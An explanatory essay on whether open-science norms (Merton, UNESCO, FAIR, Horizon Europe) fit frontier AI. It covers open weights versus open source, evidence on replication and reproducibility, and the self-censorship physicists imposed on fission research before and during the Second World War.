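# Open science norms and their limits when applied to advanced AI systems

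## What does open science ask for, and what can be open in AI?

Open science is the practice of making publications, data, code and methods available for others to check, reuse and build on. Governments, universities and research funders have written much of it into policy since the early 2000s, though the belief that scientists owe their findings to one another is much older. The practice has always had exceptions, such as hospital patients' records and some weapons research.

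Open science norms are hard to apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Companies build most of these models and sell access to them, but keep private the models themselves and much of what they know about making them. Some of their reasons are commercial, and others concern the harm that people could do with a copy of a model. Whether those reasons are good enough depends partly on what open science requires and partly on which parts of an AI system can be opened.

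### Merton's four norms

The classic statement of the ideal comes from an American sociologist, Robert Merton. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, tried to set down the rules that scientists hold each other to. He was writing during the war, when Nazi ideologues were sorting physics into Aryan and non-Aryan kinds, and he wanted to know what sort of society science needs. Nobody had ever codified the rules, so he inferred them from how scientists behave, what they write about the scientific spirit, and what makes them indignant. He arrived at four:

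- **Universalism.** Scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race, nationality or class of the person who makes it. Merton's example was that no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the Haber process, the German method for making ammonia.
- **Common ownership of findings**, which Merton called "communism", in quotation marks. A discovery belongs to the community. The discoverer gets recognition and very little else.
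- **Disinterestedness.** Scientists may have any motives they like, but the institution rewards honest work and punishes the other kind.
- **Organised scepticism.** Scientists suspend judgement and test beliefs against evidence and logic, including beliefs that churches, states or businesses would prefer them to leave alone.

Merton considered secrecy a breach of the duty that common ownership places on scientists, for several reasons. Every finding builds on earlier ones (he cited Newton's remark about the shoulders of giants), so no discoverer has much claim to own one exclusively. The purpose of science is to extend certified knowledge, and unpublished results don't do that. Scientists also gain recognition only by publishing, so self-interest normally gives them a reason to share their findings too.

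Merton's test case was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish had nothing to gain by his silence. People admired him, but with some disapproval, and Merton quoted Aldous Huxley, who called such a man "selfish and anti-social". Merton thought such harsh words only made sense if Cavendish had broken a rule.

The other norms of science depend on scientists sharing their work, because fellow experts can only scrutinise what they can see. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to this scrutiny, and he saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people.

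Merton was describing an ideal, and he knew it conflicted with commerce. He cited an 1897 American court decision that allowed inventors to withhold their inventions from the public altogether, and he called common ownership incompatible with treating technology as private property. A frontier model is both a research result and a product, so this conflict applies to it directly. Merton said almost nothing about dangerous knowledge. In a later footnote, he observed that Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into thinking about the social consequences of their work, but his passage on secrecy makes no exception for findings that could hurt people.

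### The exceptions in the movement's own charters

The modern movement began with a narrower complaint about the price of journals. In February 2002, the sixteen signatories of the Budapest Open Access Initiative called for scholarly literature to be free on the public internet for anyone to read, copy, pass on, search or use for any lawful purpose. Their declaration has no clause on hazards. It covers only work that scholars already give away without expecting payment, mostly journal articles and preprints. It therefore concerns who may read a paper once its author has decided to publish, and does not press anyone to publish.

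Data raised harder questions, because some data should not be public. *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier et al., 2016) proposed that data be findable, accessible, interoperable (in formats that other people's software can combine) and reusable. Wilkinson and colleagues meant the principles to cover algorithms, tools and workflows too. GO FAIR, an initiative that promotes the principles, explains that "accessible" requires a data holder to state the exact conditions of access, so even heavily protected data can qualify. Many people misread the word as "open". For highly sensitive data, the paper recommended publishing a rich description of the dataset and clear rules for applying to use it, so that outsiders know the data exist, what they contain and whom to ask.

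UNESCO (2021), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, went furthest in its *Recommendation on Open Science*. The definition there takes in publications, data, teaching materials, software, source code and hardware designs, and also the opening of research to people outside the scientific community. Access should be as open as possible. Then comes the exception: "Access restrictions need to be proportionate and justified." UNESCO accepts only these grounds:

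- the protection of human rights
- national security
- confidentiality
- privacy and respect for the people whom researchers study
- legal process and public order
- intellectual property rights
- personal information
- sacred and secret indigenous knowledge
- rare, threatened or endangered species

UNESCO's list of grounds for restricting access has an odd gap when applied to AI. It includes intellectual property and rare species, but not the risk that someone will use a finding to kill a large number of people. A government worried about that risk would have to justify a restriction on grounds of national security, public order or human rights. UNESCO also describes a middle course, in which specific users can access closed data or code if they meet criteria set by a competent local, national or regional authority. It expects restrictions to change over time, so material may later be opened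 or closed.

The European Union has turned a similar idea into law for its research funding programme, Horizon Europe. The governing regulation, in the consolidated text of the European Union (2025), makes open access to research data the general rule and allows exceptions on the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The permitted reasons are broad and include data protection, privacy, confidentiality, security rules, trade secrets, intellectual property, the Union's own competitive interests and the grant-holder's wish to exploit results commercially. According to *Open science in Horizon Europe*, guidance from REA, the EU agency that manages many of the grants, researchers who restrict their data must give their reasons in the project's data management plan. The rules for publications are stricter. Researchers need not write a paper, but if they do, anyone must be able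 to read it free of charge.

Withholding something for a stated and proportionate reason is consistent with open science as UNESCO and the EU define it, though withholding without giving a reason is harder to defend. Neither text binds a private company that trains a model with its own money, since UNESCO's addresses states and the EU's conditions apply to its grants.

### What an AI project can publish

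"Open" is fairly clear for a journal article, which people can either read or not. An AI model is built in several steps, and its developer can publish the product of one step and withhold the next. The developer gathers a very large body of text or other data and writes code that runs the data through a network, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Fine-tuning, a shorter and much cheaper round of further training, then usually turns the raw "base" model into something like a helpful chatbot. The developer then tests the model, writes a paper or technical report, and may offer a hosted service, in which the model runs on the provider's computers and people reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

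| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can do with it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paper or technical report | Learn the design, criticise the method, attempt something similar | Checking that the developer did what the paper describes |
| Training code | See how the developer processed data and ran the training; reuse the procedure | Rebuilding the model without the data and the computers |
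| Training data | Search for private, biased or copyrighted material; see whether test questions leaked into training | Observing how the finished model behaves |
| Weights | Run, probe, fine-tune and copy the model without asking anyone | Finding out what went into it |
| Evaluation results | Compare the model's reported scores with those of others | Confirming the scores without the test materials and access to the model |
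| Hosted access | Put questions to the model and record the answers | Examining its internals; keeping the same version for a later check |

Real releases have more separate parts than this. The European Open Source AI Index, a database of model openness, scores the base model's data and weights separately from those of the version that users get. It also scores several kinds of documentation.

The components matter for different reasons. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, points out that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data, while repurposing it depends mainly on access to the weights. Someone who mainly wants to check a developer's claims will therefore need the code and data, while someone mainly worried about misuse will look first at the weights. A developer can release the weights, the most consequential component for safety,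 and still leave scientists without much of what they need.

### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the developer withholds everything else. Companies often call such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has long maintained the definition of open-source software, objects. In October 2024 it published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which says people must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, all without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the definition calls "data information".

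The last of these is the contested one. Developers must describe all the training data, including where they got it and how they selected and filtered it, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. They must also list any data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, but they need not release the data itself.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, thought it made no sense to define open source in a way that lets developers withhold data. He argued that data is what programs a neural network, so the data is the source code, and that such a definition benefits companies that want both secrecy and the open-source label. The Open Source Initiative responds that it wants open-source AI to exist in fields where the law prevents people from sharing data,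 and Schneier granted that it had a point. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, describe the disagreement as unresolved.

In the sciences, reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and code, while replication means getting a consistent result from a new study. A good description of the data may be enough for replication, because another team can assemble similar data and see whether a similar model results, but reproducibility requires the original data. Schneier's standard is the right one for auditing a particular model, and the initiative's looser standard still requires far more than most companies provide.

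By September 2026 the debate had shifted to open weights, which scores of businesses publicly supported. Katie Steen-James responded for the Open Source Initiative in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). She agreed that open weights improve on closed models because users can run the model on their own machines, choose who hosts it, and fine-tune it without handing over their data. But their freedom to modify the model is still limited, and their freedom to study it more so, because they cannot trace an answer back to the training to find out why the model gave it. As an example of what full release allows, she cited Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and then watched the model memorise or forget it. For this they needed the full dataset and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through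 training), not the final weights.

### One model, weights without data

*How Open is DeepSeek?* (Blankvoort and Dingemanse, 2025), for example, examines each part of the release of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company had published the weights of the base and finished models, and technical reports that describe the architecture in considerable detail. It had not disclosed the training data. An early DeepSeek paper suggested that most of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but the exact mixture was unknown, and the company described its filtering too abstractly for anyone to repeat. It had also not released nearly enough training code for anyone to replicate the process.

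Anyone with suitable hardware can still run R1 privately, measure its abilities, fine-tune it and pass the result on. Blankvoort and Dingemanse write that weights cannot be meaningfully "tinkered with" without open data and code. That seems too strong, since they also describe researchers fine-tuning weights. Their index even lists Cogito, another developer's model built on DeepSeek's V3 base model.

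The questions outsiders cannot settle are mostly about how a model was made. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, noted that nobody outside DeepSeek could establish whether the company had trained on data from competitors, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly suspected. Outsiders also could not confirm the company's figures for cost and training efficiency, although some calculations suggested that the efficiency claims were at least partly true.

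Smith and colleagues mention that users found DeepSeek would not talk about Tiananmen Square. With the weights, a researcher can test for that refusal, compare the base model with the finished one to see roughly when the refusal appeared, and try to train it away. But without the training data, there may be no way to work out which documents or instructions produced it.

Some developers do release the rest. The Swiss team behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) published weights, training code and evaluation code under a permissive licence. It used only public datasets and identified the version of each. But *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) points out that even someone who rebuilds a model from a complete set of published components may not get identical weights, which makes it hard to prove that a given model came from the recipe its developer disclosed.

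Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, observe that a licence can permit people to modify a model when most of them cannot afford the computing, and that developers have no power over chip prices or export controls. Retraining costs far more than fine-tuning, so few universities could rebuild a large model even if they had every file. They could still search Apertus's training data for a suspicious passage, which nobody outside DeepSeek can do for R1.

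## How strong is the case for openness?

Anyone who can search a model's training data may find something that its developer missed or would rather not mention. Catching errors is the most familiar reason for openness in science, but advocates also say that open findings speed up later research, that taxpayers should be able to read the research they fund, and that scientists outside rich institutions deserve the same access as those inside. A person can accept some of these arguments and reject others, because they rest on different evidence and support different amounts of openness. These differences matter a good deal when publishing something could get people hurt.

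### Published findings are often weaker than they look

The need to check scientists' work depends on how often they make mistakes, but until the 2010s there was little direct evidence on how often published findings hold up. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the best-known test, in which teams of psychologists repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Despite the title, this was replication, since the teams collected new data. Each team chose a study from a limited pool and usually repeated the last experiment in the article. The teams used the original materials where they could get them, invited the original authors to criticise the plan, and registered it publicly before starting. They also used samples large enough to give them a good chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported.

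Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, meaning results that would be unlikely if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The replication teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated. When the collaboration pooled the original and replication data, assuming no bias in the original results, 68% of the effects were significant.

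SCORE, a much larger project funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, reported its results in April 2026. It drew on 865 researchers and covered fields from economics to education (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) covers the project's replication arm, which retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the retest found a significant result with the same pattern as the original. Another 40% showed no clear effect, and about 10% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median correlation dropped from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

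These rates are less certain than they look. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen definitions of success and got rates from 29% to 75%. They also retested only positive results, so the effects were bound to shrink somewhat. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) ran a numerical study tailored to the SCORE data and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether a finding has replicated. But when López-Nicolás separately reanalysed the SCORE results, combining each original with its replication and correcting for likely bias in the original, the estimates were much closer to the replication. This evidence doesn't justify the claim that "half of social science is false", but it does seem safe to say that journals publish effects that are too large, and that readers cannot tell which ones from the article alone.

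The Open Science Collaboration also mentioned two industrial laboratories that had tried to repeat landmark results in cell biology and succeeded in only 11% and 25% of cases. The laboratories did not say which studies they had tried to repeat or how, so only people who already trusted them had reason to accept the figures.

### Shared data and code make checking possible

This evidence shows that science needs checking, but not that openness makes checking more effective. Attempts to reproduce results from the original data provide better evidence of that effect.

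Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) ran that part of SCORE and reported it in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. They looked online for the data behind 600 papers from 62 journals, and emailed the authors if they found none. Authors supplied data for 24% of the papers. For another 38 papers, the team could rebuild the dataset from its original sources, such as census records. They then tested 143 papers and reproduced about 74% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original p-value.

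If papers without usable data count as unverified, the figure is 17.5% of the original 600. Miske and colleagues point out that the higher figure is probably closer to how accurately scientists report their results, while the lower one measures how much an outsider could confirm with reasonable effort.

Other teams have run similar checks under stricter sharing rules. *Reproducibility in Management Science* (2024) covers nearly 500 articles published in one journal before and after it began requiring authors to disclose data and code in 2019. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 articles from journals with mandatory sharing. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, reported on 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. The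 results depend heavily on the materials available to the checkers.

| Project | What the checkers started from | What they could reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| SCORE, as the Center for Open Science reports it | The authors' data and code | 77% of papers exactly, 91% at least approximately |
| SCORE | A dataset they had to rebuild from public sources | 11% exactly, 38% at least approximately |
| *Reproducibility in Management Science* | Accessible data and code, under the 2019 policy | Over 95% of articles, fully or largely |
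| Brodeur and colleagues | Articles from journals that require data and code | Over 85% of claims |
| Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio | The authors' final dataset | 58% of articles fully, 33% partly |
| Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio | Raw data | 28% fully, 34% partly |

The psychology results show why a partial release can fall short. Authors usually shared the cleaned dataset and the script that analyses it, but fewer than half fully shared the raw data or the code that cleaned it. During cleaning, researchers can build new variables and decide which participants to include. The checkers found a coding error or a reporting inconsistency in about 63% of the articles. Most were minor, but roughly a quarter of all the articles had at least one problem that could have affected the estimates or how readers should interpret them. Peer review had missed these errors, and outsiders found them because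 they could open the files.

### Does sharing make the research itself better?

Careful scientists may be more willing to share, so sharing could accompany reliable work without causing it. Miske and colleagues found data for 16% of papers in journals with no sharing rules and for 66% to 100% in journals with them, depending on the rule. Exact reproduction was also more common for papers from the journals with rules. But most of those journals were in economics and political science, which differ from other fields in many ways besides their sharing rules.

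The *Management Science* comparison is more helpful because it follows a single journal. *New Insights into Reproducibility in Management Science* (2023), a contributor's summary of the project, reports a rate of 55% before the policy among authors who had volunteered their materials. They did worse than authors who were later required to share, although one would expect volunteers to do better. The policy probably made authors prepare their files properly, but habits across the field were changing at the same time. Even under the policy, checkers could not get all the data for 29% of articles, and the share they reproduced falls to 68% when those articles are included.

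Experiments would be more convincing, but there are hardly any. In *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, Dudda, Kormann and colleagues (2025) searched for every study that had tested a way to improve reproducibility or replicability. Of the 105 studies they found, five were randomised, and only 15 measured reproducibility or replicability directly. The others measured stand-ins, such as whether authors shared more data after a journal told them to. They called the evidence "remarkably limited".

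The case for preregistration is weaker. Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results, so that they cannot quietly try analyses until one comes out well. The logic is good, but researchers don't always follow their plans. Of the 67 reports that Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio collected, 50 covered articles with a preregistered study. The authors departed from the plan in 42 of those, and in 17 they did not mention any of the departures. Readers can discover these departures only because the plans are public, which is some benefit, but it isn't evidence that the findings are more likely to be true. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that preregistration, large samples and open methods had produced very high replication rates. The journal retracted the paper the following year, partly because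 the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind their main claim, although they said in the paper that they had. Two outside critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, had raised the problem after going through the project's public records.

A reproducible result can still be wrong, because a bad analysis can be rerun perfectly. In another part of SCORE, at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers as they thought best. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same numerical result. Brodeur and colleagues, working with journals that require sharing, found that 72% of significant estimates held up under reasonable changes to the analysis, and that robustness was not correlated with data availability. Openness seems to be very good at letting people find errors, but there is much less evidence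 that it stops scientists from making them.

### Credit pays scientists to publish

A finding can be worth sharing even if nobody ever checks it, because other people can build on it. But it is hard to get people to share. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David gave the standard account of how science gets researchers to do so in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994).

A discovery is expensive to make but cheap to copy, and one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Society therefore gains most if everybody can use it at once. But a discoverer who gives it away cannot charge for it, so markets will pay for too little research of this kind. A government or university can pay scientists directly, but it cannot easily tell who is working hard, since a scientist with nothing to show may be lazy or just unlucky. So the funder rewards results, and the experts it relies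 on to judge those results need to see them.

Science encourages disclosure by giving the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. The second person to make the discovery adds little to what society already has, and gets little for it. Credit brings jobs, grants and prizes, but scientists can claim it only by disclosing what they found, which means giving up exclusive use of it. The rule therefore rewards both quick work and quick publication. It is harsh on runners-up, who may have worked just as hard, though Dasgupta and David noted that a regular salary, for teaching for example, removes some of the financial risk.

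However, a race for credit also gives scientists a reason to keep their work secret until they have won, and to withhold know-how that would help a rival in the next race. Scientists also get credit mainly for the published claim, and much less for spending three months tidying up a dataset for strangers, so the small number of authors who shared data with Miske and colleagues is about what the theory would predict. Dasgupta and David thought that open science differs from commercial technology mostly in its system of reward, and only secondarily in its subject or methods. A chemist who would publish a finding at a university will keep it secret at a company, which makes money from knowing something its competitors don't.

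### What happened when mice became easier to get

To test whether disclosure speeds up later work, economists look for cases where access changed but the science did not. Fiona Murray and colleagues studied one in *Of Mice and Academics* (2016). In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to two kinds of engineered laboratory mice, one prone to cancer and one that let researchers switch off genes in chosen tissues. DuPont's terms made it hard for academics to use and share the mice. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements with the company that made access much easier for academic research.

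Murray and colleagues compared later citations to the papers that introduced these mice with citations to papers on other engineered mice, whose terms had not changed. Research that built on the newly accessible mice increased. Much of the growth came from researchers who had not used them before, and the work covered a wider range of topics. Scientists did not create fewer new mice, although one might fear that openness would destroy the incentive to invent.

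Restricting data can also reduce later research. The private firm Celera sequenced many human genes before the public genome project reached them, and restricted use of its data for up to about two years. Heidi Williams found in 2013 that those genes later attracted about 20 to 30% less research and product development than comparable genes that had been public from the start. But when Bhaven Sampat and Williams studied gene patents in 2019, they found no important effect on follow-on work. A patent requires its owner to publish the invention, so perhaps the damage comes from restricted access.

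Outside such lucky cases, the evidence is thin. *The academic impact of Open Science* (Klebel, Traag and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 485 studies, most of which reported positive or mixed effects. But a large share looked at whether free articles attract more citations, which is not the same as faster progress, and only nine dealt with open code. *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (2024) notes that modelling and case studies point to savings and more innovation, but that causal evidence for these economic benefits is lacking.

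### The public's claim on work it paid for

Many people find it obvious that a taxpayer with a rare disease should not have to pay a publisher to read tax-funded research on it. This argument is about fairness and would stand even if free access had no measurable effect on science.

Governments have largely accepted the case for openness in publications. In August 2022 the White House science office told US federal agencies to make the papers they fund, and the data behind them, free to access as soon as the papers are published, with rules in force by the end of 2025. Agencies had previously let publishers keep papers behind a paywall for a year. The NIH, the largest public funder of medical research, applied the change to manuscripts accepted by journals on or after 1 July 2025. Authors must deposit the accepted version in PubMed Central, a free online archive, which releases it on the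 day of publication. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme also requires researchers to deposit papers in a trusted repository by the day of publication, normally under a licence that lets others reuse them.

Funders are more cautious about data. Since January 2023 the NIH has required most applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data, but it accepts ethical, legal and technical reasons for sharing less. Horizon Europe makes similar allowances. Even the strongest supporters of public access don't usually think that paying for a medical trial entitles taxpayers to the patients' records. Taxpayers also fund weapons laboratories, so paying for research can't by itself create a right to see all of it.

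The measured benefits to the public are fairly modest so far. *The societal impact of Open Science* (Cole, Kormann and colleagues, 2024) found 196 studies with evidence of some effect on society, mainly on education and awareness, the environment and social engagement. Most of them concerned citizen science, in which members of the public help to do the research, and far fewer concerned free access to papers. This does little to weaken the fairness argument, but it limits the benefits that anyone can promise from openness. The fairness argument also applies only to publicly funded research, so it doesn't oblige a company to share research it paid for itself.

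### Fair access for people outside rich institutions

A scientist at a poor university may be as capable as one at Harvard but lack access to the literature. Free articles fix that, but many journals replaced the reader's fee with an author's fee. *Nature* charged €9,500 when it introduced its open-access option. Publishers offer waivers to authors in the poorest countries, but a researcher in a middle-income country may still be unable to afford to publish in the journals they can now read for free.

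Klebel and colleagues found significant negative effects of open science on equity. They also concluded that the main barrier to its impact is a lack of the skills, resources and infrastructure needed to reuse what others have shared. A free dataset of many terabytes is most useful to people who already have the computers to process it. Removing a barrier to access can therefore widen the gap between well-equipped groups and others, if only the well-equipped can use what is shared.

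Still, without openness, access usually depends on somebody's permission, which can be withdrawn. Since 2002 publishers have given institutions in poorer countries free or cheap access to health journals through a programme run with the World Health Organization. In January 2011 several publishers withdrew about 2,500 journals from the scheme in Bangladesh, although doctors there had done nothing to lose their access, and began restoring them only after an outcry. Concern for equity is a decent reason not to let a gatekeeper decide who gets to read research, even if it gives little reason to think that publication will make everyone equal.

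### Do scientists believe any of this?

One possible objection to openness is that scientists praise it but don't practise it. Ian Mitroff made the classic case in 1974, after interviewing 42 prominent scientists who studied the Apollo Moon rocks. For each of Merton's norms, he found an opposite that the scientists also took seriously. The opposite of common ownership was solitariness, under which scientists may control what happens to their discoveries and secrecy can even be a duty. The opposites of disinterestedness and organised scepticism were self-interest and organised dogmatism. Mitroff thought even these had some value, because somebody has to defend an unpopular theory long enough to find out whether it works. The scientists whom colleagues considered most stubborn were also among those they most admired.

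Later surveys support some of this. Melissa Anderson and colleagues (2007) surveyed 3,247 scientists with NIH funding. Most endorsed Merton's norms, but on average they thought other scientists behaved more in line with the counter-norms. Eric Campbell and colleagues (2002) asked American academic geneticists about requests for data or materials behind published papers. Of those who had made such requests, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years, and 28% of the geneticists said they had been unable to confirm published research because data or materials were withheld.

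The fact that people often break a norm doesn't show that the norm is mistaken, since people also lie more than they think they should. The geneticists complained that secrecy had stopped them from checking things, which if anything supports openness. The surveys do show that goodwill isn't enough, and sharing was far more common in the journals that required it. Mitroff's defence of secrecy is better than it sounds, but it mostly justifies keeping quiet while an idea is fragile or a result is unchecked. It doesn't easily justify withholding the evidence for a claim after announcing it.

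### Who has to see the work

Error correction requires that competent people who don't answer to the author can get the data, code and materials and can say publicly what they found, but not everyone needs that access. Miske and colleagues note that journals of the American Economic Association have already had confidential data checked under data-use agreements, and that secure data centres let researchers reanalyse records that can't be posted online. However, whoever picks the checkers may leave out someone who would have found a mistake. Bak-Coleman and Devezer, for example, found mistakes that nobody had appointed them to look for.

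Faster progress requires giving access to more people than a panel of checkers, but not to everyone. DuPont's mice went to academic laboratories under an agreement, and research still grew. But much of the growth came from newcomers, whom a committee listing suitable users would probably have missed. Access therefore needs to be broad, with simple conditions that newcomers can meet.

The public's claim to the findings of publicly funded work requires publishing them to everyone, because citizens should not have to be experts or ask permission to see them. The public's claim to the underlying data and materials is weaker. Fair access also favours publishing to everyone, though a permit scheme could satisfy it in principle if permits did not depend on an applicant's wealth, country or connections, and if nobody could withdraw them arbitrarily.

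## How have physics and cryptography treated dangerous results?

By 1942, when Merton published his account of scientists' duty to share their findings, American physicists had been keeping papers on uranium out of their journals for about two years. No law required this; they had set up the arrangement themselves after failing to agree on one in 1939.

### Szilard's request for silence

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process physicists soon called fission. If each split released more neutrons, those could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a generating station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions for over five years. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what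 Szilard did next.

Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, about keeping fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a chain reaction he considered unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris he suspected of doing the same experiments. He warned Joliot about bombs and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. When weeks passed without a cable, the French group assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in print that fission releases neutrons.

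Fermi and Szilard had by then found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard then persuaded Fermi, who hated the idea, to ask the journal to delay printing them. Szilard's friends cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date so that nobody lost credit, but not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would circulate the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

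Joliot refused in early April. He disliked secrecy on principle, but he and his colleagues also had practical reasons. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. If a rival published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. They had also seen an American press release that wrongly described their discovery as confirming earlier American work and made it look as if the secret was already out.

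Szilard's effort failed because the French refused to withhold their results, though he had persuaded nearly everyone else who mattered. The French had decent reasons, but the consequences were bad. They promptly published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and many physicists concluded that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research.

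### How American journals stopped publishing

British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but the Americans kept publishing. When Szilard asked a government committee to act in April 1940, the only suggestion he got was that the physicists might censor themselves. He had already held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. In May he persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner had not realised it. The paper predicted that uranium in a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, which could itself undergo fission.

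Then in June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process Turner described. They had not noticed its connection to weapons. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

Meanwhile, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded the National Research Council, an American scientific body, to set up a committee on publications. According to the government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing, and he usually circulated them to a small subcommittee and told the editors what it had decided. Breit also offered authors eventual publication with the original date attached. Weart reports that within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. It helped that nearly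 every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office.

The arrangement was still nominally in effect in June 1945, though by then most physicists were doing war work and had little to submit. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because it had too little new research it could print.

Breit's committee kept important results out of print. Scientists lost credit and criticism was delayed, but these were small losses for a country about to enter a world war. But people in other countries noticed the silence. The Soviet physicist Igor Golovin recalled, in a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, that the lack of any American response to a Soviet discovery about fission helped convince his colleagues that the Americans were building a bomb. Censoring journals also did not stop Soviet agents from taking designs from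 inside the American project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### The graphite story

A measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons has become the standard example of secrecy that worked. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. A senior colleague at Columbia sided with Szilard, and the figure stayed secret.

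German physicists then ran their own experiment, decided that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and spent the war trying to get enough heavy water. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon's neutron absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute most of this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They went back to the German reports and recalculated the measurements. Physicists express neutron absorption in millibarns, and the modern figure for pure carbon under these conditions is about 3.2. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen got 7.5, close to 7.8, the highest value at which another German physicist thought a reactor could work. Bothe and Jensen had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, but so had Fermi. The larger problem was that their graphite, the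 purest that Germany made in quantity, contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly.

After the war, Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist in the German programme, blamed Bothe for leaving air between the graphite blocks. Park and colleagues calculate that even 1% air would have more than doubled the reading, so Heisenberg's explanation is very unlikely.

The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle identified the boron in the graphite within months. In its February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged the impurities but rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Making good graphite required high-quality coke, and Germany was severely short of coke for steel. The Americans had also nearly given up on graphite before they found an oil company in Pennsylvania whose coke was exceptionally pure.

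Fermi's secret figure was 3.0 millibarns, the value Heisenberg had predicted from theory in 1939, so publishing it would have confirmed a German guess. The Germans might then have looked for boron sooner, and their army might have been more patient, but publication could not have given them clean coke. Withholding the figure was sensible given what the Columbia physicists knew at the time, but it probably wasn't what kept Germany from building a reactor.

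### Secret from the moment of creation

The physicists had always meant their censorship to be temporary. Many of those who built the bomb opposed continuing it in peacetime and argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012). Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to prove this by working out what they could about how the bomb functions, starting from the official history. Early in 1946 they compiled a book for publication, but the War Department objected.

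In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made a category of information called "restricted data" secret from the moment it existed. Ordinarily, information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Restricted data covered the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of material for them, and the use of that material to generate power. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and it stayed secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that releasing it would do no harm. On a literal reading, a person with no security clearance who worked out a weapon design independently would break the law by showing it to a friend.

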